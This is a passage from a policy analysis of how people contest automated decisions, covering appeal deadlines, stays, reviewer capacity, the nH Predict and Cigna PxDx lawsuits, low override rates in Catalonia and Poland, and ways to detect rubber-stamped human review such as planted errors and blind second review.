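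The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The Medicare Advantage figure, 67 per cent, covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so the drop from 80.7 per cent may not reflect a real decline. First appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage than in the other two kinds of plan. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other plans. A federal inspector has suggested that automatic review may encourage insurers to examine their refusals closely at the first appeal, which would help explain the higher success rate.

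The length of the filing window can't explain why so few people appeal. Marketplace patients have 180 days, while Medicare Advantage patients had about 60 in 2024 and appealed far more often. A patient still waiting for an operation has a stronger motive to appeal than one disputing a bill, and her doctor may well file the appeal for her. Not knowing about the right to appeal also plays a part. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

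### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The success rate of appeals covers only the refusals that people appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 appeals succeed. The success rate is 80 per cent however many of the other 900 refusals were mistakes. If a tenth of those were mistakes, the insurer made 170 mistakes in all, or 17 per cent of its refusals. If half were, it made 530, or 53 per cent.

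People who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a lot at stake, so their success rate probably overstates the error rate among people who don't appeal. But someone who didn't appeal because she never saw the letter may have just as strong a case. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied.

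To find the error rate, a deployer has to re-examine decisions that nobody contested, and Michigan is a rare case of one that did. The state went back over 62,784 fraud findings from the MiDAS period that had become final without an appeal. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer program had resolved, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. Altogether it overturned 43,928, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an article by a Michigan business association. That is about 70 per cent. (The figure of 93 per cent that often appears in accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews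 take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported.)

Only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total, had ended in an appeal. OPEN MINDS reports that the auditor found fraud confirmed in just 8 per cent of appeals. The uncontested cases included 43,928 wrong findings. Applying the appeal results to those cases would have produced an estimate of almost 58,000, some 14,000 too many. Assuming that people who did not appeal agreed with the finding would have missed all of them.

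Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so they had to repay only that sum rather than up to five times as much. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, according to the federal district court. In 7.5 per cent of the reversals counted by May 2017, the deciding information was already on file but had arrived after the original decision, too late for anyone to consider it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

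### The case for a short window

A short deadline makes a decision final sooner, and it means people raise disputes while witnesses remember what happened and offices still have the files. Robodebt supports the argument about evidence, although in that case the government was the one that waited. A public body that gives people 30 days to appeal because evidence goes stale should find it hard to justify accusing them over events from six years ago.

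People with more time may be less likely to act at all. Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy tested this in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010) by handing out pastry shop vouchers that expired after either three weeks or two months. People with the longer deadline were more confident that they would use their vouchers, but only 6 per cent did, compared with 31 per cent of those with three weeks.

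In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire, a task somewhat like filing an appeal. With a deadline of five days, 60 per cent returned it. With three weeks the share fell to 42 per cent, and with no deadline to 25 per cent. Stephen Knowles, Maroš Servátka and colleagues found a different pattern in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2022), when they invited people in New Zealand to take an online survey that would earn a donation for charity. A month's deadline produced the fewest responses, as the theory predicts, but people responded most when the invitation gave no deadline. One possible reason is that a long deadline makes a task seem unimportant, while a request with no deadline can seem urgent.

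These experiments are good evidence that people put things off, but weaker evidence for a 30-day limit on appeals, because the participants had everything they needed on the first day, while the tenant is still waiting for her landlord to send the data. If anything, the experiments support a fairly short window that opens once she has the reasons and the data, since she is responsible only for delay after that point.

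### Reminders, late filing and new facts

A deployer can also counter procrastination by sending reminders. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text messages cut missed court dates for minor offences in New York by about a fifth, and a clearer summons form cut them by 13 per cent. A message a week before the filing window closes would cost a deployer almost nothing. It has to use a different channel from the original notice, though, because someone who missed the notice could miss the reminder too. Teddy Broe, for example, would not have seen reminders that MiDAS sent to his old account.

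The usual remedy for people who receive no message is late filing for good cause, where the deployer accepts an appeal after the deadline if the person had an acceptable reason for missing it. Michigan had such a rule throughout the MiDAS period, but the notices did not mention it. The rule also did little for people who found out late, because until 2018 the agency could not reopen a case more than a year after it had mailed or delivered the decision, however good the reason. In WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017), Steve Gray, who ran an unemployment clinic at the University of Michigan, said the agency was correcting most of its mistakes but still fighting people who had never received the notice and had taken over a year to discover what had happened.

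The time limit for appealing a fraud finding is now three years. It is still counted from the date the decision is mailed, so it can expire before the person knows there is anything to appeal. Lillian Scott protested almost four years after her notices, which would have been too late under either the old limit or the new one. She got another chance only because the court held that the fraud notice was inadequate.

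It seems reasonable to count the time from the day the person learned of the decision, and to let the deployer prove an earlier date from its own records. The objection is that anyone can say a letter never came. An administrative judge did not believe Scott when she said this, and one of the three judges at the Michigan Court of Appeals dissented and would have left the rulings against her in place. But deployers are usually better able than claimants to settle the question. An online account can record whether anyone opened a document, and a returned envelope is fairly strong evidence that nobody opened the letter.

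The agency can also harm people while it decides whether their appeals are late. In a later Michigan case, more than 23,000 people said the agency had wrongly asked them to repay pandemic benefits before it determined whether their appeals were on time. The proposed settlement averaged just over $1,400 per person, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic era class action* (2025).

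Good-cause exceptions cover people who had a reason for missing the deadline. Others reasonably let it pass because they see nothing wrong in the notice. If a tenant learns six months later that her landlord's system ignored findings of no fault, she has a new fact that more diligence would not have uncovered. A rule could give her 30 days from that discovery to appeal, but refuse the extra time to someone who had the same document all along. When the deployer itself finds the error, it knows which other tenants the system scored in the same way. It can write to all of them and open a new appeal window, or re-examine their cases without waiting for anyone to file, as Michigan eventually did.

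## How fast must a review be finished, and what happens meanwhile?

How long a person can reasonably wait for a review depends on what she loses in the meantime and whether a successful review can restore it. An agency that wrongly stops a man's disability payments for three months can later send him what it owes in one sum. But a patient whose insurer wrongly stops paying for rehabilitation may go home unable to walk, and a later payment can't replace the therapy she missed.

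Since the 1970s, American courts have decided cases on whether the government must give people a hearing before it stops their benefits or can do so afterwards.

### Two Supreme Court cases on benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments until it had offered her a hearing where she could speak and question witnesses. Recipients had almost nothing else to live on, so someone who lost her payments by mistake would have to contest the decision while also trying to find food and rent money, and even a fair hearing some months later would come too late.

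Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against George Eldridge, who had asked for a hearing before the government stopped his Social Security disability benefits. The vote was six to two, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter. The majority called due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, "flexible" and set out three things to weigh. The first is the person's interest in keeping what they have. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk. The third, weighed against the other two, is the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that more procedure would take.

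The majority thought Eldridge's case weaker than a welfare recipient's on all three factors. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so he was more likely to have something else to live on. Officials relied mostly on doctors' written reports, which he could answer in writing, so a chance to speak would add little. Holding a hearing before every cut would be expensive, and so would paying people in the meantime if they turned out not to qualify. Eldridge could still have a hearing afterwards, and claimants who won got full back payment, according to the encyclopedia article *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

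But that hearing and its result took more than a year to arrive, and back payment replaces only the income lost in the meantime. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure after the payments stopped, and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

The test also needs an estimate of how often the existing procedure goes wrong, which is hard to get. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those appealed to a late stage. A deployer that has never re-examined its uncontested decisions also has difficulty estimating its error rate.

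### A benefit cut, a job rejection and a removed post

Due process binds public bodies, so private employers and social media companies don't have to provide a *Mathews* hearing. The three *Mathews* considerations are still useful, and Colorado's draft test of when a review is commercially reasonable is similar to them.

Suppose a public body's system averages a claimant's yearly income, as Robodebt did, and recommends stopping her housing benefit. She could lose her home. The risk of error is high, and asking her employer for the payroll record would remove most of it at little cost. All three considerations favour checking her income before stopping the benefit. *Mathews* offers the public body little support, because the majority trusted written evidence from doctors, which is much stronger than an averaged income.

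In one of the Colorado Department of Law's draft examples, an employer's system picks 10 people to interview from 87 applicants. A rejected applicant has less at stake than the benefit claimant, since a successful appeal would only get her an interview, but she needs an answer within days. If all 77 rejected applicants asked for a 90-minute review, the employer would need about 115 hours, or most of a month's work for one person. If the reviewer instead spent ten minutes on the entry each applicant disputes, the reviews would take about 13 hours and could be finished before the interviews start. For most of the applicants, a short review by then would be worth more than a thorough one on day 45.

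A removed post usually matters less, and the platform can easily restore it. But some posts, such as an invitation to a demonstration on Saturday, soon become useless. Large platforms also handle so many complaints that even a few extra minutes on each would be a serious burden. It therefore makes sense to review most removals briefly and to put posts about imminent events at the front of the queue. Leaving every post up during the review would be a poor rule because it could harm somebody outside the dispute, such as a woman whose private photographs the user had published.

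### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage, the private insurance for older Americans, has several deadlines for deciding appeals. When a plan refuses to approve care in advance, it has 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal. If that wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery, she can ask for an expedited appeal, which the plan must decide within 72 hours. The plan must expedite the appeal if her doctor says the case is urgent.

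A patient has far less time to contest the end of care in a nursing home. The notice must reach her at least two days before coverage stops, and she has until noon the day after she receives it to request a fast appeal, according to the legal publisher Nolo's *How to File a Fast Medicare Appeal of a Hospital Discharge*. The request goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews cases for Medicare.

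If the notice arrives at four o'clock on Monday afternoon, she has 20 hours to appeal. The insurer then has until the end of Tuesday to send her records to the reviewer, who has until the end of Wednesday to decide. Her coverage may also stop on Wednesday. The government originally proposed at least four days' notice, with the appeal taking place during that time, according to the Federal Register (2003).

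Twenty hours is very little time for someone who is recovering from a broken hip and whose daughter is at work. The deadline is workable only because she can file by telephone and the insurer has to prove that she doesn't need more care. The Colorado tenant had to find the flaw in her own record, and could have done nothing useful by noon the next day.

A patient who misses the noon deadline can still ask for a review, but the reviewer has longer to decide, and the patient is not protected from the cost of her care unless she wins. An older, harsher version of the regulation, reproduced by the legal site FindLaw, sent patients who missed the deadline back to their insurer and barred a fast appeal by anyone who had already left the nursing home by the date in the notice.

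If a hospital patient appeals her discharge in time, Medicare covers the hospital's charges until noon on the day after the reviewer's decision, according to Nolo. In a nursing home, coverage ends at the time given in the notice unless the patient wins her appeal. But if the reviewer's decision is late because the insurer was slow to provide the records, the insurer pays for the extra days.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

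Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026) tells his story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of health insurers. Lokken's estate and other patients sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth, in November 2023.

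The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much care she will need. The plaintiffs allege that the company used it in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow it. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. Potter notes that people often quote this figure as the program's error rate, although, according to the complaint, patients challenged only about 0.2 per cent of refusals.

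UnitedHealth has called the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and patients plan care. The company says its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care, but only a physician can refuse it, after reviewing the individual case.

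The plaintiffs also allege that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately sent another refusal, so she had to start again, and that it paid the few claims that got near the final stage so that no case could reach a court. If this is true, a fast appeal gave patients very little. A patient could win on Wednesday, receive a new notice on Friday and have until noon on Saturday to appeal again. One remedy would be to require the insurer to identify a change in the patient's condition before issuing another notice.

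In response to UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case, Judge John Tunheim threw out five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The two remaining claims, both about contracts, depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

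Patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare coverage, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because the wait would cause irreparable harm and finishing the appeals would be futile. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true, and he made no finding that they were. He noted that his court had previously found no irreparable harm where benefits continued during an appeal. UnitedHealth would have had a much better argument for making these patients finish their appeals if it had kept paying in the meantime.

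No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left that question for later and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design and use, but not its source code. She also cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the program, in 2019. The increase is a good reason to examine the documents, but it doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

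In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs say they overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised review by clinicians (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops people from claiming damages over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise it. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

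The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set the earlier timetable. The plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved since, but even on that timetable the trial would come more than four years after the lawsuit began and more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

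### When a stay matters more than speed

A short deadline is enough if the reviewer can answer before any harm occurs. A stay, which suspends the decision during the review, matters more when the harm begins at once or when a good review takes time. If an engineer has to examine the system, or another organisation has to find its records, a shorter deadline may rush the reviewer into a wrong answer. A stay gives the reviewer time to do this work while protecting the person from the decision's effects.

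The deployer pays instead, at least when its original decision was right. Suppose a stay costs a benefits office $1,500 in payments it can't recover from a claimant who loses. Suppose also that, without a stay, a claimant who should have won is evicted and suffers $6,000 of harm that back payment won't repair. If *p* is the chance that an appeal succeeds, the stay is worth its cost when *p* × 6,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1,500, which means when *p* is above 20 per cent. In the health insurance figures given earlier, at least a third of appeals succeeded in every category.

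However, a stay may lower that success rate. If anyone who appeals gets another month's payment, people with hopeless cases have a reason to appeal too. This is a fair objection to open-ended stays, especially where reviews are slow, because a hopeless appeal is worth more the longer the review takes. A deployer can limit the problem by rejecting plainly baseless appeals within a few days.

It can also suspend only part of an outcome. In another Colorado example, a system leads a landlord to charge a new tenant a $2,500 deposit, though others have paid as little as $1,500 for flats of the same size. The tenant could pay $1,500 and move in, then pay the other $1,000 if she loses the review. A bank that plans to send a customer's debt to a collection agency can wait for the review to finish, though it would receive its money a little later.

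Some decisions can't be suspended while they are reviewed. An insurer can't suspend its refusal of an operation without paying for the operation, which leaves nothing to appeal. Speed is that patient's only protection, which is a good argument for the 72-hour deadline. A job applicant loses her chance once the employer has hired someone else, because giving her the post would mean dismissing a person who did nothing wrong. The employer could keep one interview place open for successful appeals. Once the post is filled, it can offer her compensation or an interview for the next vacancy, but by then she may have taken a worse job.

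### How many reviewers a deadline requires

A deployer that promises an answer within 45 days, as Colorado requires, may have too few reviewers to give one. For example, an organisation that receives 3,000 appeals a month, each taking 90 minutes, needs 4,500 hours of review a month. After leave, meetings and training, a reviewer has about 120 hours a month for this work, so the organisation needs 38 reviewers.

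Suppose the organisation receives 3,000 appeals a month and has 30 reviewers, who can complete 2,400. The backlog then grows by 600 a month. Nobody outside notices at first, because a new appeal waits only about a week. After six months, 3,600 appeals are waiting, which is as many as the reviewers can complete in 45 days, so the organisation begins to miss its 45-day deadline. After a year, 7,200 people are in the queue and a new appeal takes three months.

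| Reviewers | Minutes per review | Reviews a month | Effect on a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 2,400 | Grows by 600 a month |
| 30 | 72 | 3,000 | Stays the same |
| 38 | 90 | 3,040 | Shrinks by 40 a month |
| 45 | 90 | 3,600 | Shrinks by 600 a month |

If the number of appeals doesn't fall, the organisation can meet the deadline only by adding staff or by cutting the average review from 90 minutes to 72. A manager who can't hire will be tempted to shorten every review. Losing 18 minutes isn't rubber-stamping, although very short reviews can be a sign of it. The reviewer still has to open the file and write the answer, so they will probably spend less time reading the evidence.

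An organisation that hires late also needs either years or extra reviewers to clear its backlog. If it waits six months and then goes up to 38 reviewers, it can meet the deadline again, but it will need seven and a half years to clear the backlog. Clearing it in six months would take 45 reviewers. Even an organisation that starts with 38 has almost no spare capacity. If two of them are ill for a month, 120 cases pile up, and the remaining backlog takes three months to clear after they return.

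A stay gives the organisation a reason to hire reviewers sooner. Suppose it keeps a benefit of $600 a month going to each of 3,600 people until their reviews are over. The organisation then pays out $2.16 million a month. If half of these people eventually lose and it can't recover what it paid them, the stay costs it $1.08 million a month. Eight more reviewers at $8,000 each would cost $64,000 a month. Without a stay, the organisation keeps the money while people wait, so its budget looks better the longer reviews take.

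### Different deadlines for different cases

Setting the same deadline for every case forces a choice between speed and care that many cases don't require. Forty-five days may be too short to audit a faulty system but is far too long for a patient whose care ends within days.

One option is tiered deadlines, which are shorter for urgent cases. *Medicare Program Appeal Rights for Certain Changes in Patient Status* (Federal Register, 2024) lets certain patients file an expedited appeal when their hospital reclassifies them from inpatients to outpatients under observation, since they can lose coverage for the stay. Those who don't file in time can use a standard appeal, which has similar steps but no expedited time limits for either side. Missing the short deadline therefore means a slower appeal, which seems a much fairer penalty than losing the right to appeal.

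The sorting should depend mainly on when the harm becomes irreversible, because a case's difficulty doesn't determine its urgency. If the deployer grants a stay, it can safely move many cases to the slower tier. But sorting 3,000 appeals a month at three minutes each would take 150 hours, which is more time than one reviewer has.

Tiers also don't add capacity. If 600 of the monthly appeals are urgent and the 30 reviewers review those first, they have time for only 1,800 of the other 2,400. The ordinary cases then begin to miss the 45-day deadline after four and a half months instead of six.

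To meet both deadlines without more staff, the organisation has to spend less time on the cases that don't need it. UnitedHealth says that about 2,000 of its care coordinators can approve care, while only about 122 physicians can refuse it. An appeals office could likewise let any reviewer grant a clearly justified appeal after a short look, and require the full 90 minutes before anyone refuses one. If a third of the 3,000 appeals took 20 minutes and the rest took 90, the work would take about 3,333 hours. Adding 150 hours for sorting would bring the total to about 3,483, which is within the 3,600 hours that 30 reviewers have.

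## How can a rubber stamp be told from a real review?

An organisation with too few reviewers can still meet its deadline if they approve the system's recommendations without opening the files. The person affected usually can't tell whether this happened. The organisation can, but only if it measures more than how often its reviewers disagree with the system.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, has a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). The company lists the diagnoses for which it will pay for a given test or treatment, and the system flags claims that don't match. A doctor employed by Cigna then signs the refusals in batches. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna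 doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each it would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, which suggests that the company knew how little time they were spending.

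Cigna told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said these reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, argued that reviewing a small claim by hand can cost more than paying it. He has a point about cost, and a doctor who reads the file may have little to add where a policy plainly excludes a test. But the list can be wrong about a particular patient. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test as not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a deficiency. An outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

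Patients who sued Cigna in 2023 had insurance plans promising that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used an algorithm to issue the refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. In the judge's view, the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

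The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. He also dismissed part of the case, partly because Cigna had shown that PxDx never handled three of the patients' claims. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two remaining patients and Cigna proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, to finish their written arguments by March 2027 on whether the two can represent everyone else.

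### Low override rates in Catalonia and Poland

Few organisations record their reviewers' speed as closely as Cigna did, so critics often point to the override rate instead. Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and staff can change the result. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they did so in only 3.2 per cent of cases. *RisCanvi*, a profile by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, concludes that staff mostly seem to accept the system's evaluation by default.

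Eticas also cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violent offences, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend. That figure is not an error rate, since a "medium" rating doesn't mean a prisoner is certain to reoffend. It also doesn't show whether the staff who accepted the ratings had looked at anything else.

In a later audit, the data firm Dribia examined records from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, Euronews (2024) reported. But RisCanvi had failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who were violent in prison were likely to reoffend, and it underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. Staff who know the prisoners should correct the system more often in these groups. If they override it as rarely there as elsewhere, that would be stronger evidence of rubber-stamping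 than the overall override rate of 3.2 per cent.

Poland's override rate was lower still. From 2014, its job centres used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to official figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. Clerks had little time for each person, and some worried about how their supervisors would react to a change. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

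Spain's police rely heavily on VioGén, a program that scores the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The score helps determine what protection she gets. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study of RisCanvi and VioGén, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. That may be right, but the study relies on laws, technical assessments and official documents, which can't show how many wrong scores an officer would notice.

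### Why an override rate proves little

The table compares five hypothetical reviewers. Four review a system that makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong. The fifth reviews a system that makes only 50 mistakes. The table assumes that changing a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct ones changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
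|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 400 | 0 | 0% | 400 |
| Catches a quarter of the errors | 100 of 400 | 96 | 1.96% | 396 |
| Catches three quarters | 300 of 400 | 96 | 3.96% | 196 |
| Changes 396 cases at random | About 16 of 400 | About 380 | 3.96% | About 764 |
| Perfect, with a better system | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |

The reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors also changes 1 per cent of the 9,600 correct recommendations, or 96 cases, and so leaves only four fewer wrong decisions than approving everything would. Someone who changes 396 cases at random has the same override rate as the reviewer who catches three quarters of the errors, but nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions.

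Poland's override rate of 0.58 per cent is therefore about what an excellent reviewer would produce if the system were right 99.5 per cent of the time. It's hard to believe that a short questionnaire sorted unemployed people that accurately, but that doubt is based on the questionnaire, and the override rate can't confirm it.

The rate is still useful as a warning sign. If an organisation assigns cases at random and most reviewers change about 40 in every 1,000, it should look into why one of them has changed none. It should also be suspicious if the rate halves in the month when the workload doubles. But if a manager sets a target of 4 per cent, reviewers will probably meet it whether or not they read more files.

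### Employers who looked mainly at the best scores

The override rate can also hide who gets a review. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a study of employers that use automated recruitment tools. The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so in practice the tool had rejected them. Yet most of the employers believed that the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward.

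In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person issued them. A green candidate in the same recruitment round may have had a real review.

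Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool rates 40 green and 160 red. The manager reads only the green applications carefully and turns down 20 of them. The override rate is 10 per cent, which looks healthy, but every override went against an applicant the tool had favoured, and no applicant rated red had any chance of a correction. An organisation should therefore calculate the rate separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

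The ICO doesn't say how many rejections went unread, so its findings don't show how common this is among British employers. It cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. Employers can do this legally if they provide the safeguards for automated decisions, including a way to contest them. Employers that believe a reviewer's click makes these safeguards unnecessary are in greater legal difficulty.

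The ICO counts it as human involvement in a decision when a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate. It does not count managers' help in choosing the weights behind the scores, because that happens long before anyone applies.

### Uber and Ola in court

Dutch judges faced a similar question when drivers sued Uber. The company had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It said that employees on a specialist team had examined the signals from its software and made the decisions themselves. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the human involvement Uber had described was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

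In the Ola case, decided the same day, the appeal court looked at scores that estimated the probability of fraud and profiles that affected which drivers got rides. It treated these as automated decisions with significant effects, so the drivers had a right to information about how the scores and profiles worked.

The drivers could not have proved what happened inside Uber's offices. They won on this point because the court expected Uber, which had the records and employed the reviewers, to give more than a general description of its process. An organisation that may have to defend its reviews should therefore collect evidence while it carries them out.

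### Planted errors

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors. The organisation adds cases with recommendations it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue, and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

The test doesn't need many cases. A reviewer who catches 10 of 40 planted errors probably has a true detection rate between 14 and 40 per cent, and one who catches 30 probably has a rate between 60 and 86 per cent. So 40 cases are enough to distinguish the reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors from the one who catches three quarters, although their override rates differ by only two percentage points. Finding 40 natural errors in a system that is wrong 4 per cent of the time would mean rechecking about 1,000 cases.

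A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 planted errors, so the organisation also has to count how many correct recommendations each reviewer changes. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. A wrong date of birth is easy to plant and spot, but if the organisation plants nothing else, its reviewers will only get better at checking dates. The Colorado tenant's problem was a missing document, which a reviewer can notice only by asking what should have been in the file.

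Somebody must also remove each planted case before a letter goes out. Invented applicants are safer than real files with altered recommendations, though they take longer to make convincing. Trainers can also use planted errors to teach reviewers, but a test should include errors they haven't practised on.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The organisation then compares the results. The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the system, because rubber-stamping would occur in those cases.

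Suppose a second reviewer checks 500 of the 10,000 cases in the table. The sample should contain about 20 wrong final decisions if the first reviewer catches a quarter of the system's errors, and about 10 if the first reviewer catches three quarters. Chance could easily move either number by five or more, so 500 second reviews may distinguish these two reviewers less clearly than 40 planted errors would. At 20 minutes a case, the second reviews would also take about 167 hours. However, a second reviewer can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

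Two careful people can differ over the same evidence, so disagreement doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was wrong. The organisation can measure how often this happens by giving some cases to two blind reviewers. If they disagree with each other on 8 per cent of cases, a similar rate of disagreement with the first reviewer is no cause for alarm. A third person can settle the disputed cases. Reviewers who all have the same incomplete file may agree and all be wrong, so for part of the sample someone should get the original documents from the employer, doctor or landlord.

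A cheaper version is to have the first reviewer record a judgement before seeing the system's output. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, Colorado's August draft listed this among the evidence that could show a decision was independent under one of two proposed standards. The recorded judgements can also help detect automation bias. Suppose a reviewer's first judgement differs from the system's in 100 cases, and the reviewer gives way in 90 of them. Someone can check a sample of the 90 to find out whether the system was right or the reviewer was showing automation bias.

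### Time and records

Time is easier to measure, and a very short review is hard to defend. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so a 6,000-word file takes about 25 minutes. A reviewer who approves the outcome after two minutes hasn't read most of it. Two minutes may be enough if the case depends on one fact. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law, an organisation refuses a grant to a home buyer whose income is above a $75,000 limit. A reviewer can compare a payslip with that limit quickly, but needs much longer to judge whether a tenant was at fault in a dispute. An organisation should therefore set the expected time by the type of case as well as the length of the file.

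An average review time can also mislead. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each of 90 cases and an hour on each of the other ten, the average is just over six minutes. The organisation should look at the shortest reviews and compare the times for favourable and unfavourable recommendations. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study would stand out in such a check. A long review proves much less than a short one, because someone can leave a file open during lunch, and reviewers who know that their managers are checking the times will learn to leave files open.

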